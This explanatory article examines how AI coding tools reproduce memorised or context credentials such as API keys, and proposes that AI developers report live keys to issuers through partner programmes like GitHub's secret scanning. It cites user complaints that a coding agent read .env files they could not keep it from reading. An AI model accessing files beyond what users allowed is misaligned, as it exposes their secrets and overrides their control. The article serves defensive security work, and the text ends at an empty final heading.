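# Reporting working credentials that AI coding tools reveal: secret-scanning partner programmes as a model

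## Leaked credentials and how a coding tool comes to repeat one

Most programs that use an online service prove that they may do so by sending a secret string of characters with each request. The string may be an API key (an API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other software calls), an access token or a database password. Such strings are called credentials, and anyone who has one can get access to the service. Security writers often call them "secrets". The issuer is the company that creates a credential and can cancel it, as Amazon Web Services does for its cloud computers and Stripe for its payment system. The holder is the person or organisation the issuer gave it to.

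In an imaginary example, a developer called Dana opens an account with Nimbus, a weather-data company. Nimbus generates the key `nimbus_k4Tq9ZrB3vYp7hW2bXdM` and records that it belongs to Dana's account. Dana's program sends the key with each request for a forecast. The Nimbus server looks up the key, confirms that it is valid and returns the forecast.

Anyone who had Dana's key could make the same exchange. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, with no further proof of identity. The standard covers one family of access tokens, but an ordinary API key works the same way. Someone on another continent who reads Dana's key off a web page can order forecasts on Dana's account, and the server cannot distinguish those requests from Dana's. Exposure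 can be reduced by making tokens expire quickly, as with Jones and Hardt's sample token, which lasts an hour, but long-lived keys are still common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to tie the credentials of AI agents to particular hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to outside tools. About 53% of them relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

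A credential is live while the issuer's service accepts it. Many exposed credentials are not live. A survey of public GitHub that *Agent Authenticator* also cites found 24,008 secrets in one type of configuration file, and 2,117 of them (about 9%) were valid.

### Why deleting a leaked key does not help

Keys mostly leak because developers write them into code that they then publish. Dana pastes the Nimbus key into a file called `forecast.py` and uploads the project to GitHub, the best-known host, meaning a platform that stores and publishes other people's code. This mistake is very common. The same survey counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) discusses a comparable count for 2024, 23.8 million, from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection. The paper points out that the count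 depends on what the detector treats as a secret, and that finding a secret does not establish that it was live or that anybody misused it. It also cites earlier research in which many keys stayed valid long after their developers had published them.

Suppose Dana notices and deletes the line. Git, the version-control system underneath GitHub, keeps every earlier version of a file, so anyone who looks at the history can still find the key. Dana can rewrite the history too, but according to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old version may survive in clones and forks (copies that other people have made), in cached pages, and in pull requests that refer to it. Dana cannot remove the key from other people's clones. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, a page from a handbook for researchers, warns that deleting the whole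 project does not solve the problem either. These steps also don't remove the key from any copy that an AI company may already have collected.

Revocation, the permanent cancellation of a credential by its issuer, works by changing the issuer's record rather than the copies. Once Nimbus marks the key as cancelled, its server rejects every request that carries the key. Every copy stops working at the same moment, including any inside an AI model.

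It also stops working for Dana. Rotation is meant to prevent this interruption: the holder obtains a new credential and moves every program over to it before having the old one revoked. Published advice differs on how quickly to revoke. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* refers to revoking and rotating compromised credentials quickly. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* tells readers to start planning the rotation but to revoke nothing yet, since a changed key can bring down a production system in places nobody expected. Both have a point. A thief can use the key while the holder plans, and how much that matters depends on what the key opens and what runs on it. Usually only the holder knows what runs on it.

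### How a model comes to store a key

Here, an AI developer is a company that trains a coding model or runs a tool built on one. Training starts with a corpus, a very large collection of code and text, much of it from public repositories. Software splits the text into tokens, each a few characters long. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

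Write *c* for the code that precedes Dana's key and *s₁, s₂, … sₘ* for the tokens of the key. The probability that the model writes out the whole key is a product:

P(key | c) = P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c, s₁) × … × P(sₘ | c, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Training on `forecast.py` raises each of these factors. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) observes that the training procedure does not distinguish a credential from any other text.

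A model can improve its predictions of most code by learning patterns, such as a closing bracket following an opening one. A random key has no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it. The model can then reproduce that specific string from its training corpus, which researchers call memorisation.

This makes an exact key much better evidence of memorisation than an exact piece of ordinary code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on particular functions with earlier versions that had not yet been trained on them. On one set of Python functions, the trained model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, but the earlier version reproduced 1.2%. The earlier version may have been trained on near-identical code from elsewhere, or the code may have been predictable. A model that had never encountered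 Dana's key could not predict it or guess it by luck, because twenty characters drawn from 62 letters and digits allow about 7 × 10³⁵ combinations.

Still, a model does not memorise every string that appears once in its training data. The main cause of exact reproduction is repetition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped sequences that occurred from 2 to 900 times in a training corpus, and found that the share a model could reproduce rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Strings with only a few copies were seldom reproduced, but some were. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in code, with a rank correlation of 0.804 between how often a fragment occurred in the training data and how often it appeared in the output (1 would be a perfect match in order). The output included keys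 copied from the training data. That model was small and is now very old.

Correlations of this kind don't prove that repetition causes memorisation, because text that occurs often may also be easier to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a corpus containing texts they had inserted, deciding at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Some of the texts were made-up biographies that included a random identifier, which is about as close to an API key as the study comes. With 16 copies, a model of 8 billion parameters could supply missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. The fullest prompts asked it to choose among candidate answers, which is easier than writing out a key unaided, and identifiers did not behave quite like other details. Even so, the random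 assignment makes the effect of repetition hard to dispute.

In the experiment, the number of copies needed also depended on the size of the corpus. The same insertions left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while those confined to the last quarter were reproduced most readily. Corpora and models have both grown, with opposite effects on memorisation, so these results cannot establish how often a current tool repeats a key.

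One key can acquire many copies as Dana uses it in several files, other developers fork the project, and somebody pastes `forecast.py` into a tutorial. AI developers do remove duplicates, but the makers of the model that Yang and colleagues studied deleted only identical files. A forked file with one altered line would stay in the training data, along with the key. Repetition probably also makes a model more likely to reproduce harmless strings, because people copy the sample keys in a service's documentation most.

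### Three origins of the same string

Suppose a coding tool is helping someone write a weather program, and a line containing `nimbus_k4Tq9ZrB3vYp7hW2bXdM` appears on the screen. The string could have got there in three ways.

The key may be a memorised credential. In this case the user is Omar, who has never heard of Dana, and the model has reproduced the key from its training corpus because the surrounding code resembles `forecast.py`. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) established that code-completion tools can memorise hard-coded credentials. The key was probably public at some point, so other strangers may already have found it, and its holder has no part in the conversation and no way of knowing about it. However, training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions, as Meeus and colleagues note, and *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* adds that companies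 may collect private code, prompts and records of agents' work without permission. A key that reached the corpus this way may never have been public, so its appearance on Omar's screen could be its first exposure to an outsider.

Alternatively, Dana is the one using the tool, and the string is a context credential, which the tool has copied from material it received while working. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how this material builds up. Before each call to the model, the tool assembles a block of text, the context window, from the developer's request, source files, configuration and error messages. An agent that runs commands then adds their output and tries again. Dana has sensibly kept the key out of the code, in a separate settings file named `.env`, but the tool reads that file and writes the key into the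 new program. Jha and colleagues think this kind of hard-coding is most likely when users ask for a complete working example. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists less visible routes, including written instructions and text that a program prints while running. Developers cannot always keep the file away from the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that they could not stop it from reading `.env` files.

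In this case, Dana's key has gone only from Dana's disk to the AI developer's servers and back to Dana's screen, so it is not yet public. The danger is that Dana will publish the new file without noticing the key in it. Revoking the key at once might break a working service to prevent a leak that never happens. A context credential can also belong to someone else, if the tool picked it up from a web page or a colleague's repository.

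The last possibility is that Nimbus never issued the string. The model has learned what Nimbus keys look like, with their prefix and twenty characters, and has made up the rest. The invented credential gives no access to anything. Jones and Hardt require that an attacker cannot feasibly guess a token that stands for a stored permission, and a model that makes one up is in effect guessing. The harm is confusion, or a wasted report to Nimbus.

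A live key, a dead key and an invented one look identical on screen. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that code models produce both real keys and invented ones in the correct format, and that a model tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens of the real ones. These probabilities are a useful hint, though the two groups overlap. They also do not show whether a key is live, because the researchers counted a key as real if the service accepted it or if they could find it in public code, where it may have been dead for years.

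The information needed to sort these cases is split between the AI developer and Nimbus. The developer can search the context window, and the training data if it has kept it, so it has a fair chance of working out where a string came from. But it cannot tell whether the string is live without trying someone else's key on someone else's service. Nimbus can tell from its own records whether the key is live and who holds it, but it never sees the tool's output.

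Code hosts already address a similar problem through partner programmes, in which the host scans public code and reports matching credentials to their issuers. Could AI developers do the same for live credentials that their coding tools output? And what changes when the company that finds a credential also trained its model on it?

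## How a partner programme gets an exposed credential revoked

GitHub has reported leaked credentials to the companies that issued them since 2018. Before that, it searched only for its own. GitHub (2018) describes the old scanner as running whenever somebody uploaded code and looking only for strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, the format of GitHub's tokens at the time. But developers also publish keys to cloud services by mistake, and a thief can use those to read customers' data or mine cryptocurrency on someone else's account. Such leaks put the issuer at risk as well as the holder, and many cloud companies had already asked GitHub for help. GitHub began a private trial with several of them in April 2018 and opened a public test version in October.

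The programme grew quickly, from 21 issuers in 2020 (GitHub, *Adafruit and Samsara join our token scanning program*, 2020) to 36 by June 2021, when GitHub announced that OpenAI had joined, and more than 100 by 2023 (GitHub, 2023). GitHub now refers to hundreds. Recent additions include the email service Resend (GitHub, *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring*, 2026) and the AI coding company Lovable Labs (GitHub, *Secret scanning coverage updates*, 2026).

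### From the issuer's pattern to GitHub's report

Suppose Nimbus, the imaginary weather-data company whose key Dana published, wants to join. It contacts GitHub and accepts the terms. Then, following the instructions in GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, it supplies a name and a matching pattern for each type of credential, a test account from which GitHub can generate sample keys, and the web address of an endpoint, which is a program on Nimbus's servers that receives messages from GitHub.

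The pattern is a regular expression, a compact way of describing a set of strings. For Nimbus it might be:

`nimbus_[A-Za-z0-9]{20}`

This matches the prefix `nimbus_` followed by twenty letters or digits.

GitHub searches for the pattern in public repositories and in public packages on npm, the main store of shared JavaScript code. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, it also searches issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project), pull requests, discussions and wikis. Some services require two strings together, such as an identifier and a secret. For those, GitHub sends an alert only if both are in the same file, because neither string gives access alone.

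Searching for many patterns at once was an engineering problem in 2018. Ordinary software for regular expressions stops at the first match, so GitHub would have had to read every upload once for each issuer. It instead adopted Hyperscan, an Intel library that finds matches for many patterns at once. Hutchings (2019), a product manager at GitHub, reports that developers pushed almost nine million commits (recorded changes to a project) on a typical day in 2019, and that GitHub scanned the public ones within seconds. The computation required is therefore unlikely to stop an AI developer from scanning its tools' output.

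When GitHub finds Dana's key in `forecast.py`, it sends Nimbus a message like this one:

```json
[
  {
    "token": "nimbus_k4Tq9ZrB3vYp7hW2bXdM",
    "type": "nimbus_api_key",
    "url": "(public address of Dana's forecast.py)",
    "source": "content"
  }
]
```

A single message can carry many matches. For each match, the `token` field holds the matching string and `type` holds the name that Nimbus gave to the pattern. The `url` field holds the address where GitHub found the string, though GitHub warns issuers that it may be empty. The last field, `source`, records the kind of place, such as a file, a commit, a comment on an issue or an npm package. The permitted values include "manual submission" and "unknown", but none stands for the output of an AI model. The format would need only one more value to include it.

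The message doesn't identify Dana as the key's holder, and GitHub doesn't need to know who the holder is. If Omar, the stranger from the earlier example, uploads a program containing the same key, the address in the message leads to Omar's repository, but Nimbus looks up the key in its own records and still finds Dana's account.

Nimbus also has to know that the message really came from GitHub, so GitHub signs each one. GitHub keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, it computes a short digest of the text with a standard function, SHA-256, and uses the private key to produce a signature for that digest. It puts the signature in a header, a line of data sent ahead of the message, and a second header identifies the public key to use. Nimbus fetches that key and checks the signature against the text it received. The check fails if a single character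 has changed, even if Nimbus only tidied the spacing itself, so GitHub tells issuers to check the raw text.

A valid signature proves who sent the report, but not that the key is live or was ever at the stated address. Nimbus has to trust GitHub about the address, but can check its own records to see whether the key is live. A forged report could do only limited damage. Somebody who sent a million guesses would get nothing revoked, since none would match a real key, though the volume of reports might slow the endpoint down. Somebody who had Dana's key could get it revoked at a bad moment, but could also do much worse with it.

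### Telling a key from a string that looks like one

In the partner programme's first year or so, GitHub sent issuers a billion candidate credentials. Hutchings, who reported the figure, said it might include false positives, meaning strings that match a pattern but aren't credentials. It must have included many false positives or many repeats. Nine million commits a day is about 3.3 billion a year, so a billion distinct, real credentials would mean about one new credential for every three commits, which is surely too many.

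GitHub's own tokens were once hard for scanners to identify because they were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, the same format Git uses for commit identifiers. In 2021 GitHub introduced a new format, and it recommends the same design to other issuers. A personal access token now begins with the prefix `ghp_`, followed by 30 random letters and digits and a six-character checksum.

Scanners recognise a token mainly by its prefix. The prefix contains an underscore, which never occurs in standard Base64, a common way of writing data as text, so Base64 data cannot produce the prefix by accident. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false positives down to 0.5%. The token's thirty random characters, drawn from an alphabet of 62, give about 178 bits of randomness, compared with 160 in the old format.

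The checksum is a number that anyone can calculate from the rest of the token by a fixed rule. GitHub uses CRC32, which gives a 32-bit number, and writes the result in six characters, using letters and digits. Six is the fewest that can represent every 32-bit number. A scanner that finds a possible token repeats the calculation and compares the result with the token's last six characters.

There are 2³² possible checksums, or 4,294,967,296. If a string has the right prefix and length but ends in a random 32-bit number, it passes the test with probability

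1 / 2³² ≈ 1 / 4,300,000,000

A scanner that checked a million such strings a day would wrongly accept about one every twelve years. Six random characters would pass even less often, about once in 57 billion tries, because most six-character combinations do not correspond to any 32-bit number.

This helps identify invented credentials. To get the ending of a made-up GitHub token right, a model would have to calculate the CRC32, and predicting likely text helps little with that. An AI developer could therefore discard nearly all invented tokens of this type without sending anything to GitHub.

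However, a key that GitHub revoked years ago still passes the test. CRC32 also does not prevent deliberate forgery, since anyone who knows the rule can add a correct checksum to a made-up string, as can a coding agent by running a few lines of code. Many issuers don't use checksums at all. Nimbus's twenty characters do not include one, so this test cannot expose an invented Nimbus key.

Issuers also change their token formats. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) began replacing the 40-character tokens it gives installed apps with signed tokens of about 520 characters. The prefix, `ghs_`, stayed the same, but GitHub warned developers that patterns expecting exactly 36 characters after it might not match the new tokens. An AI developer that copied a list of patterns and never updated it would gradually miss more keys. A standing arrangement with issuers would help, because they know when their formats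 are about to change.

### What the issuer does with the report

PyPI, the index from which programmers download shared Python packages, has documented the issuer's side of the process in detail. An attacker with a PyPI token may be able to publish a malicious version of somebody's package. According to PyPI's *Token Scanning*, when a report arrives, the software first checks the reporter's signature, then checks each token's format and searches the database for it. If the token is there, the software deletes it, records the event in the account's security log and emails the owner.

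PyPI tokens also contain a signature, which the software does not check at this stage. PyPI considers a leaked identifier reason enough to delete the token. An AI model might reproduce a token's identifier but garble the rest, and PyPI might then delete the token because of a copy that would not have worked.

According to GitHub, each issuer decides whether to revoke the credential, issue a new one or contact the holder, depending on the risks. Crates.io, which distributes packages for the Rust programming language, disables tokens automatically within a few seconds of upload. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also revokes automatically. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing new versions of programs, emails the affected user, as GitHub reported when the company joined. Zuplo, which manages access to other companies' APIs, lets its customers choose between an email and automatic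 revocation, according to GitHub.

Usually only the holder of a key knows what will break when it stops working. Zuplo's arrangement handles this problem rather well, because the holder can make the decision calmly in advance and no one has to wait for an answer while a thief may be using the key. But it depends on customers choosing sensibly before anything has gone wrong, which many won't do.

AI developers already take part in the programme as issuers. When OpenAI joined in 2021, GitHub announced that OpenAI would automatically disable the keys GitHub forwarded. OpenAI also immediately disables any of its keys that it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Anthropic joined in August 2024, and GitHub wrote that Anthropic would revoke the tokens it received and notify the affected users. Both companies can therefore receive reports and cancel keys. But in the programme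 GitHub reports keys to their issuers, so membership does not commit either company to report anyone else's keys, including those that appear in its own models' output.

Issuers can choose to tell GitHub whether each string was a real credential. They return the label `true_positive` or `false_positive` with either the token itself or its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the token. GitHub already has the token, so it can compute the same hash and match the two. It can then use the labels to improve patterns that catch too many harmless strings. The labels don't record whether a credential was live or whether the issuer revoked it. In 2019, Hutchings wrote that GitHub did not receive figures from issuers on how many of the tokens were valid.

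### What the partner agreement requires

GitHub's current partner agreement (GitHub, 2026) took effect on 17 March 2026. Under its terms, a "detected credential" must be a string that GitHub's scanner found in content hosted on the GitHub platform. On an ordinary reading, this excludes a key that GitHub's own coding tool, Copilot, writes on a user's screen, because nobody has yet stored it in a repository. If the user uploads the finished program to a public repository, the key comes within the definition and GitHub reports it like any other. The programme therefore already catches some of the credentials that coding tools reveal, but only after a user has published them.

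Most of the obligations fall on the issuer. It may use the data only to verify that the credential is valid, to revoke or quarantine it, and to notify the account holder. GitHub forbids using the data for marketing, studying competitors or building a list of GitHub users who are customers. Nimbus may not pass the data to anyone else, including its own subcontractors and sister companies, unless the law requires it to. If someone gains unauthorised access to the data, Nimbus must inform GitHub within 72 hours.

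Nimbus must also delete the address, source and type of each match within 30 days of finishing its checks and any action that follows. An address can reveal a person's username, the name of a project and the path to a file, and thousands of addresses together could show a lot about how GitHub's users work. The rule does not cover the credential itself, because the credential belongs to one of the issuer's own customers. An AI developer's reports might need stricter rules, because a note of where a memorised credential appeared could include part of Omar's conversation with the tool, and Omar has no connection with Nimbus.

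GitHub does not guarantee that its matches are accurate, complete or prompt, and it may end the programme without notice. Its total liability to an issuer is capped at 100 dollars. Exceptions to the cap include fraud, wilful misconduct, use of the issuer's patterns beyond what the licence allows, and each side's duty to cover certain claims by outsiders. That duty arises only if one of the parties has seriously breached the agreement or broken the law. If Nimbus cancels Dana's key after an accurate report and Dana's weather service fails during a storm, the agreement provides no compensation for Dana, who is not a party to it.

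These terms let GitHub report a credential at little risk to itself, even when it is not sure. An AI developer would probably want similar protection before sending strings that its model may have invented.

The agreement does not clearly oblige the issuer to revoke anything. The issuer's endpoint must confirm receipt of a report within 15 seconds, but it can do that without cancelling the key. GitHub may suspend an issuer whose endpoint keeps missing that limit and who does not fix the problem. GitHub's instructions, which form part of the agreement, list revocation and notification among the steps for joining. But in the detailed passage, GitHub says that issuers "can" add revocation, leaves the method to them, and recommends that they treat every reported secret as public and compromised. Despite reporting to issuers, many keys in public code still work. Truffle Security counted 543,699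 still live in July 2026 in *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026).

Under the agreement, an issuer may also give GitHub more detail than the true and false labels, such as what it did about each report and how long it took. All of this feedback is voluntary, so GitHub can run the programme for years without learning what happened to most of its reports.

One clause gives GitHub a permanent licence to use issuers' patterns in any security scanning product and lets it release software containing them under an open-source licence. Where GitHub does so, an AI developer or any other company can search for the same credentials without negotiating with every issuer. It would still need each issuer to agree to receive its reports.

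### Public code and private code

GitHub decides where to send a match mainly by who can read the file. If the repository is public, GitHub reports the match straight to the issuer, and the repository's owner cannot turn this off. If the repository is private and scanning is switched on, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who committed the key, and they decide what to do. If a public repository has its own scanning enabled, GitHub sends both the report and the alerts.

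GitHub reports public matches directly to the issuer because the issuer can act immediately. Its caution with private matches also makes sense, because a key in a private repository has reached only the people with access to that repository, who may all be Dana's colleagues. The case for cancelling such a key without warning is as weak as it is for most context credentials.

There is an exception to this division. If a customer turns on automatic validity checks, GitHub may share an exposed token with its issuer to find out whether it still works, according to GitHub's product terms. Dana's employer could then learn that a key in a private repository still works and replace it in good time. For a context credential, this seems a better model than automatic revocation, provided the user has agreed to it.

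In November 2026, GitHub (2026) began previewing a feature that scans the logs of automated jobs for credentials. These logs contain the text that programs print as they run. A program can print a key that no person typed into the log, much as a coding tool can write one into its answer. Matches go to the repository's own list of alerts. The feature is off by default and limited to certain enterprise customers. It sends no notifications during the preview, so someone has to check the list.

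Gists do not fit easily into either category. A gist is a short piece of code that people share through a link. Anyone with the address can open an unlisted gist, but many users supposed that these gists were private because GitHub labels them "secret" and hides them from other people's searches. In November 2025 GitHub started to report keys in unlisted gists to the keys' issuers, as it does with keys in public repositories. It now treats such a key as exposed because a stranger could read it, without waiting for evidence that one has. A memorised credential is somewhat similar because any user of the tool might obtain it, although there is no link to share and the user would have to arrive at a suitable prompt.

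### The same arrangement outside GitHub

GitLab, another code host, describes its smaller version in *Automatic response to leaked secrets*. When its scanner finds a GitLab personal access token, GitLab revokes it immediately and emails the owner. It can do this without consulting anyone because it both hosts the code and issues the token. It has to report other companies' credentials to the companies that issued them. It notifies Amazon Web Services about access keys, Google Cloud about several kinds of key, and Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, about Postman keys. Postman then notifies the owner.

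GitLab's messages to issuers closely resemble GitHub's. They are signed in the same way and contain the token, its type and the address of the file, but have no separate field for the source. If the issuer's server returns an error, GitLab resends the message.

GitLab's coverage is much narrower than GitHub's. GitHub scans every public repository for its partners' credentials, whatever the owner pays. GitLab responds automatically only in public projects on Ultimate, its most expensive plan. It gives a technical reason for this limit and has said it is tracking an extension to all plans. For now, if Dana published an Amazon key in a project on a cheaper plan, GitLab would not notify Amazon, although the key would be just as easy to steal. An AI developer would also have to choose whether to cover free users or only paying ones, and the person whose key is at risk may not use the tool at all.

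Some companies that are not code hosts can also report exposed credentials this way. PyPI adopted GitHub's format for its own reporting service, and PyPI's *Secret reporting API* invites other finders to apply, though PyPI admits them case by case. A new reporter needs a signing key and a web address on a trusted domain where PyPI can fetch the public key. By contrast, GitHub (2026) lets anyone submit exposed GitHub tokens for revocation. PyPI acknowledges each report but does not disclose the outcome, presumably so that reporters cannot use the service to find out which tokens are live.

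An AI developer could meet most of PyPI's technical requirements with little work, but would have difficulty providing the public address where the finder discovered the token. GitHub's own messages may leave that field empty, but PyPI requires it, and a line of code on Omar's screen doesn't have a public address. The developer would have to trace the token back to a public file, perhaps through its training data, or persuade PyPI to accept a report without an address.

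## The case for AI developers reporting to issuers as hosts do

When a coding tool shows Dana's key to Omar, the company behind the tool could send the key to Nimbus in nearly the same message that GitHub would have sent. Nimbus would look up the key, cancel it and email Dana. No AI developer appears to have announced such a scheme for its models' output, so the case for one, though good, is inferred from what hosts and issuers already do.

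An AI developer would be sending issuers a kind of report they already handle, so the most expensive part of the arrangement, the issuers' own systems, already exists. Hundreds of issuers run servers that accept reports at any hour, and many have decided how to respond. Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software automatically, revokes any of its tokens that GitHub finds in a public repository and notifies both the token's owner and the administrators of the owner's organisation. When PyPI joined the programme, GitHub (2021) said the whole process, from scanning the code to disabling the token, took a few seconds.

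The issuer also checks whether a key still works, so the developer never has to test a stranger's key. Testing thousands of keys would be hard to justify to their holders, and in some countries it might also be hard to defend in court.

A developer has good reason to hide the key from Omar, who would otherwise have a working key until Nimbus revoked it. GitHub does something similar with push protection, which blocks an upload that contains a recognised secret. But hiding the key without reporting it would protect Dana only from the users of that one tool. Other AI developers may well have trained on the same public file, and strangers may have clones of it, but revoking the key would make those copies useless too.

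Google comes closest to doing this already. *Stop Leaked Credentials in Their Tracks with Veles* (Dungs, de Nysschen and Lucas, 2025) introduced a free scanner that Google was building into its search of hundreds of millions of public packages, repositories and Docker images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The first version recognised two kinds of Google Cloud key and keys for RubyGems, an index of shared Ruby packages. Google planned to add automatic checks of whether a key was active and, later, help with revocation. This work covers stored files and not what Google's models write, but a large AI developer has evidently decided that looking for other people's leaked keys is worthwhile.

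### From a line of output to a report

The developer would start by scanning each response, any files an agent writes and any commands it runs for issuers' patterns. It has to scan the assembled text because the model produces a key a few characters at a time. GitHub's rule that a paired identifier and secret must appear in the same file would miss some credentials, because a coding agent may write the two to different files. Searching the whole session would catch these pairs, but it would also match some identifiers and secrets that don't belong together.

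Next, the developer would discard strings that cannot be real, such as those that contain the word "EXAMPLE" or a row of dots, or that fail the issuer's checksum, if it uses one. PyPI tokens allow another test, because each token contains its own restrictions, which anyone can decode without PyPI's signing secret. GitGuardian decoded leaked tokens this way to learn, among other things, whether each was for PyPI or its separate test site. A string that does not decode is not a usable PyPI token, so the developer can discard it without contacting anyone.

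Then, in the most important step, the developer would compare each remaining string with everything the tool received during the session. If the string was in Dana's `.env` file, in the output of a command or on a web page the tool fetched, it is a context credential. Tools often shorten or discard the early parts of a long session, so it would be safer to store a SHA-256 hash of every pattern match as it comes in and compare hashes later.

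If an AI coding tool reveals a key from the user's own files, the developer should warn the user privately and not report the key. But the developer should report a stranger's key that the tool found on a public web page, because anyone could read that page. The developer can also give the issuer the page's address. Such keys fit the existing partner programmes better than keys the model memorised in training.

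The strings that are still unexplained are either memorised or invented. To avoid searching its entire training corpus each time, the developer could look them up in an index of the corpus strings that matched an issuer's pattern, with the address each came from. If a long random string is in the index, the model almost certainly memorised it. If the same string occurs in thousands of unrelated files, it is probably a sample key from an issuer's documentation. If it isn't in the index, the model probably made it up, or changed a character of a real key and so made it useless.

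The lookup can fail if the developer has deleted part of the corpus. A company that builds its tool on another company's model has no corpus to search, so it would need the model's maker to do the lookup. Building the index also requires finding the keys in the training data, and a rival proposal is for the developer to remove them before training.

Finally, the developer would sign a report and send it to the issuer, which could reply with GitHub's true and false labels. A more useful reply for an AI developer would include whether the key was live when the report arrived, because that would measure how often its tool gives out working keys. Issuers that keep individual outcomes to themselves, as PyPI does, could instead send a monthly total of the developer's reports that concerned live keys, which would tell a thief nothing about any particular key.

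### A batch of 1,000 matches

Suppose a developer's scanner produces 1,000 matches in a day. Every number in this example, including those in the table, is invented.

| Step | Strings removed (invented) | Strings left (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Match output against issuers' patterns | 0 | 1,000 |
| Merge repeats of the same string | 200 | 800 |
| Drop placeholders and strings that fail a checksum | 300 | 500 |
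| Set aside keys from users' own files, and warn those users | 370 | 130 |
| Set aside strings found neither on a fetched public page nor in the corpus | 75 | 55 |
| Drop sample keys from documentation | 5 | 50 |
| Report to issuers, who find 34 already cancelled and 4 they never issued | 38 | 12 live keys, which the issuers revoke |

Of the 50 strings that the developer reports, 10 came from public pages that the tool had fetched and 40 from the training corpus.

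Suppose that 300 of the 370 keys from users' own files are live. A developer that reported every string that looked real, without comparing it with the session's input, would get 300 of its users' working keys cancelled to catch a dozen exposed ones. GitHub does not have this problem with public repositories, because every key it finds there is already exposed. An AI developer therefore cannot simply run GitHub's scanner on its output and forward the results.

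Whether to report the 75 untraced strings is harder to decide. Perhaps two of them are live keys from a part of the corpus that the index missed. Sending all 75 would raise the number of live keys caught from 12 to 14, and the number of reports from 50 to 125. The developer should probably send them to an issuer that looks strings up automatically, because the extra reports would add very little work, but should probably not send them to a small issuer whose staff read each report.

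Results from real searches also shrink when filtered, though in different proportions. GitGuardian counted 19,586 matches for PyPI tokens on GitHub, but only 4,869 different strings. About three-quarters of the matches were repeats, compared with a fifth in the invented batch. Removing malformed strings and tokens for the test site left 3,714. GitGuardian was searching stored files, so a model's output may have a different mix.

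### What the message would contain

For Dana's key, the developer could send Nimbus this:

```json
[
  {
    "token": "nimbus_k4Tq9ZrB3vYp7hW2bXdM",
    "type": "nimbus_api_key",
    "url": "",
    "source": "model_output"
  }
]
```

The `token` field needs no change. For the `type` field, a developer could start from GitHub's published list of credential types and confirm the names with each issuer.

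GitHub's format permits the empty `url`, but Dana would then learn that the key had leaked but not where. If the developer's index holds the address of `forecast.py`, the developer can fill in the field. Nimbus would then also learn that the developer had trained on the file, which the developer may prefer to keep quiet.

GitHub would have to add `model_output` to its list of sources. The nearest existing value is `Manual_submission`, which GitHub lists without defining. The name suggests that it covers reports people make by hand, though GitHub may use it differently. It would be a poor label for automatic reports from an AI company, because issuers may want to treat those differently from manual ones. A new value would not affect at least one issuer, PyPI, which ignores every field except the token, its type and the address.

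The signature needs more work. Nimbus's server checks signatures against GitHub's public key and would reject a message signed by the AI developer, so Nimbus would have to add the developer's key as a second trusted key. PyPI designed its software to allow for this by separating the code that checks a reporter's signature from the code that handles the token, so adding a reporter requires changing only the signature check.

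The partner agreement is more awkward because GitHub requires an issuer's endpoint to check for GitHub's signature on every incoming request. Read literally, that means Nimbus would have to give the AI developer a different address. If Nimbus has also built a service that tells GitHub whether a key is valid, it must restrict that service to GitHub's authorised systems. But the agreement doesn't stop Nimbus from setting up a second address that runs the same software.

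### Keys that nobody can report

Some credentials have no issuer to receive a report. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 522 patterns for particular providers, along with generic patterns for secrets such as RSA private keys and PostgreSQL connection strings. A connection string can contain a database's address, a user name and a password. Only the people who run that database can change the password, and they are unlikely to have an endpoint for leak reports. GitHub also uses AI to detect ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format, but it does not offer to check whether these or the generic secrets are valid.

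If Omar's tool reproduced a stranger's database password, the developer could hide it but would usually have nobody to report it to. This gap is serious because a database password may open a whole company's customer records, while Dana's key only orders weather forecasts. GitHub's programme has the same gap, but GitHub can at least alert the repository's owner if scanning is switched on. An AI developer has no such relationship with the person whose password its model memorised.

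Older credentials are also harder to recognise. Hex, the package index for the Elixir and Erlang languages, changed its keys to suit GitHub's scanner. *Support GitHub Secret Scanning*, a proposed change to Hex's software, adds the prefix `hexpm_` only to newly generated keys, before a string of hexadecimal characters. Older keys without the prefix are as hard for a scanner to identify as GitHub's old hexadecimal tokens were. Memorised credentials come from code that is months or years old by the time a model repeats it, so AI developers would encounter more of these old formats than a host that scans today's uploads.

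### Who should carry the reports

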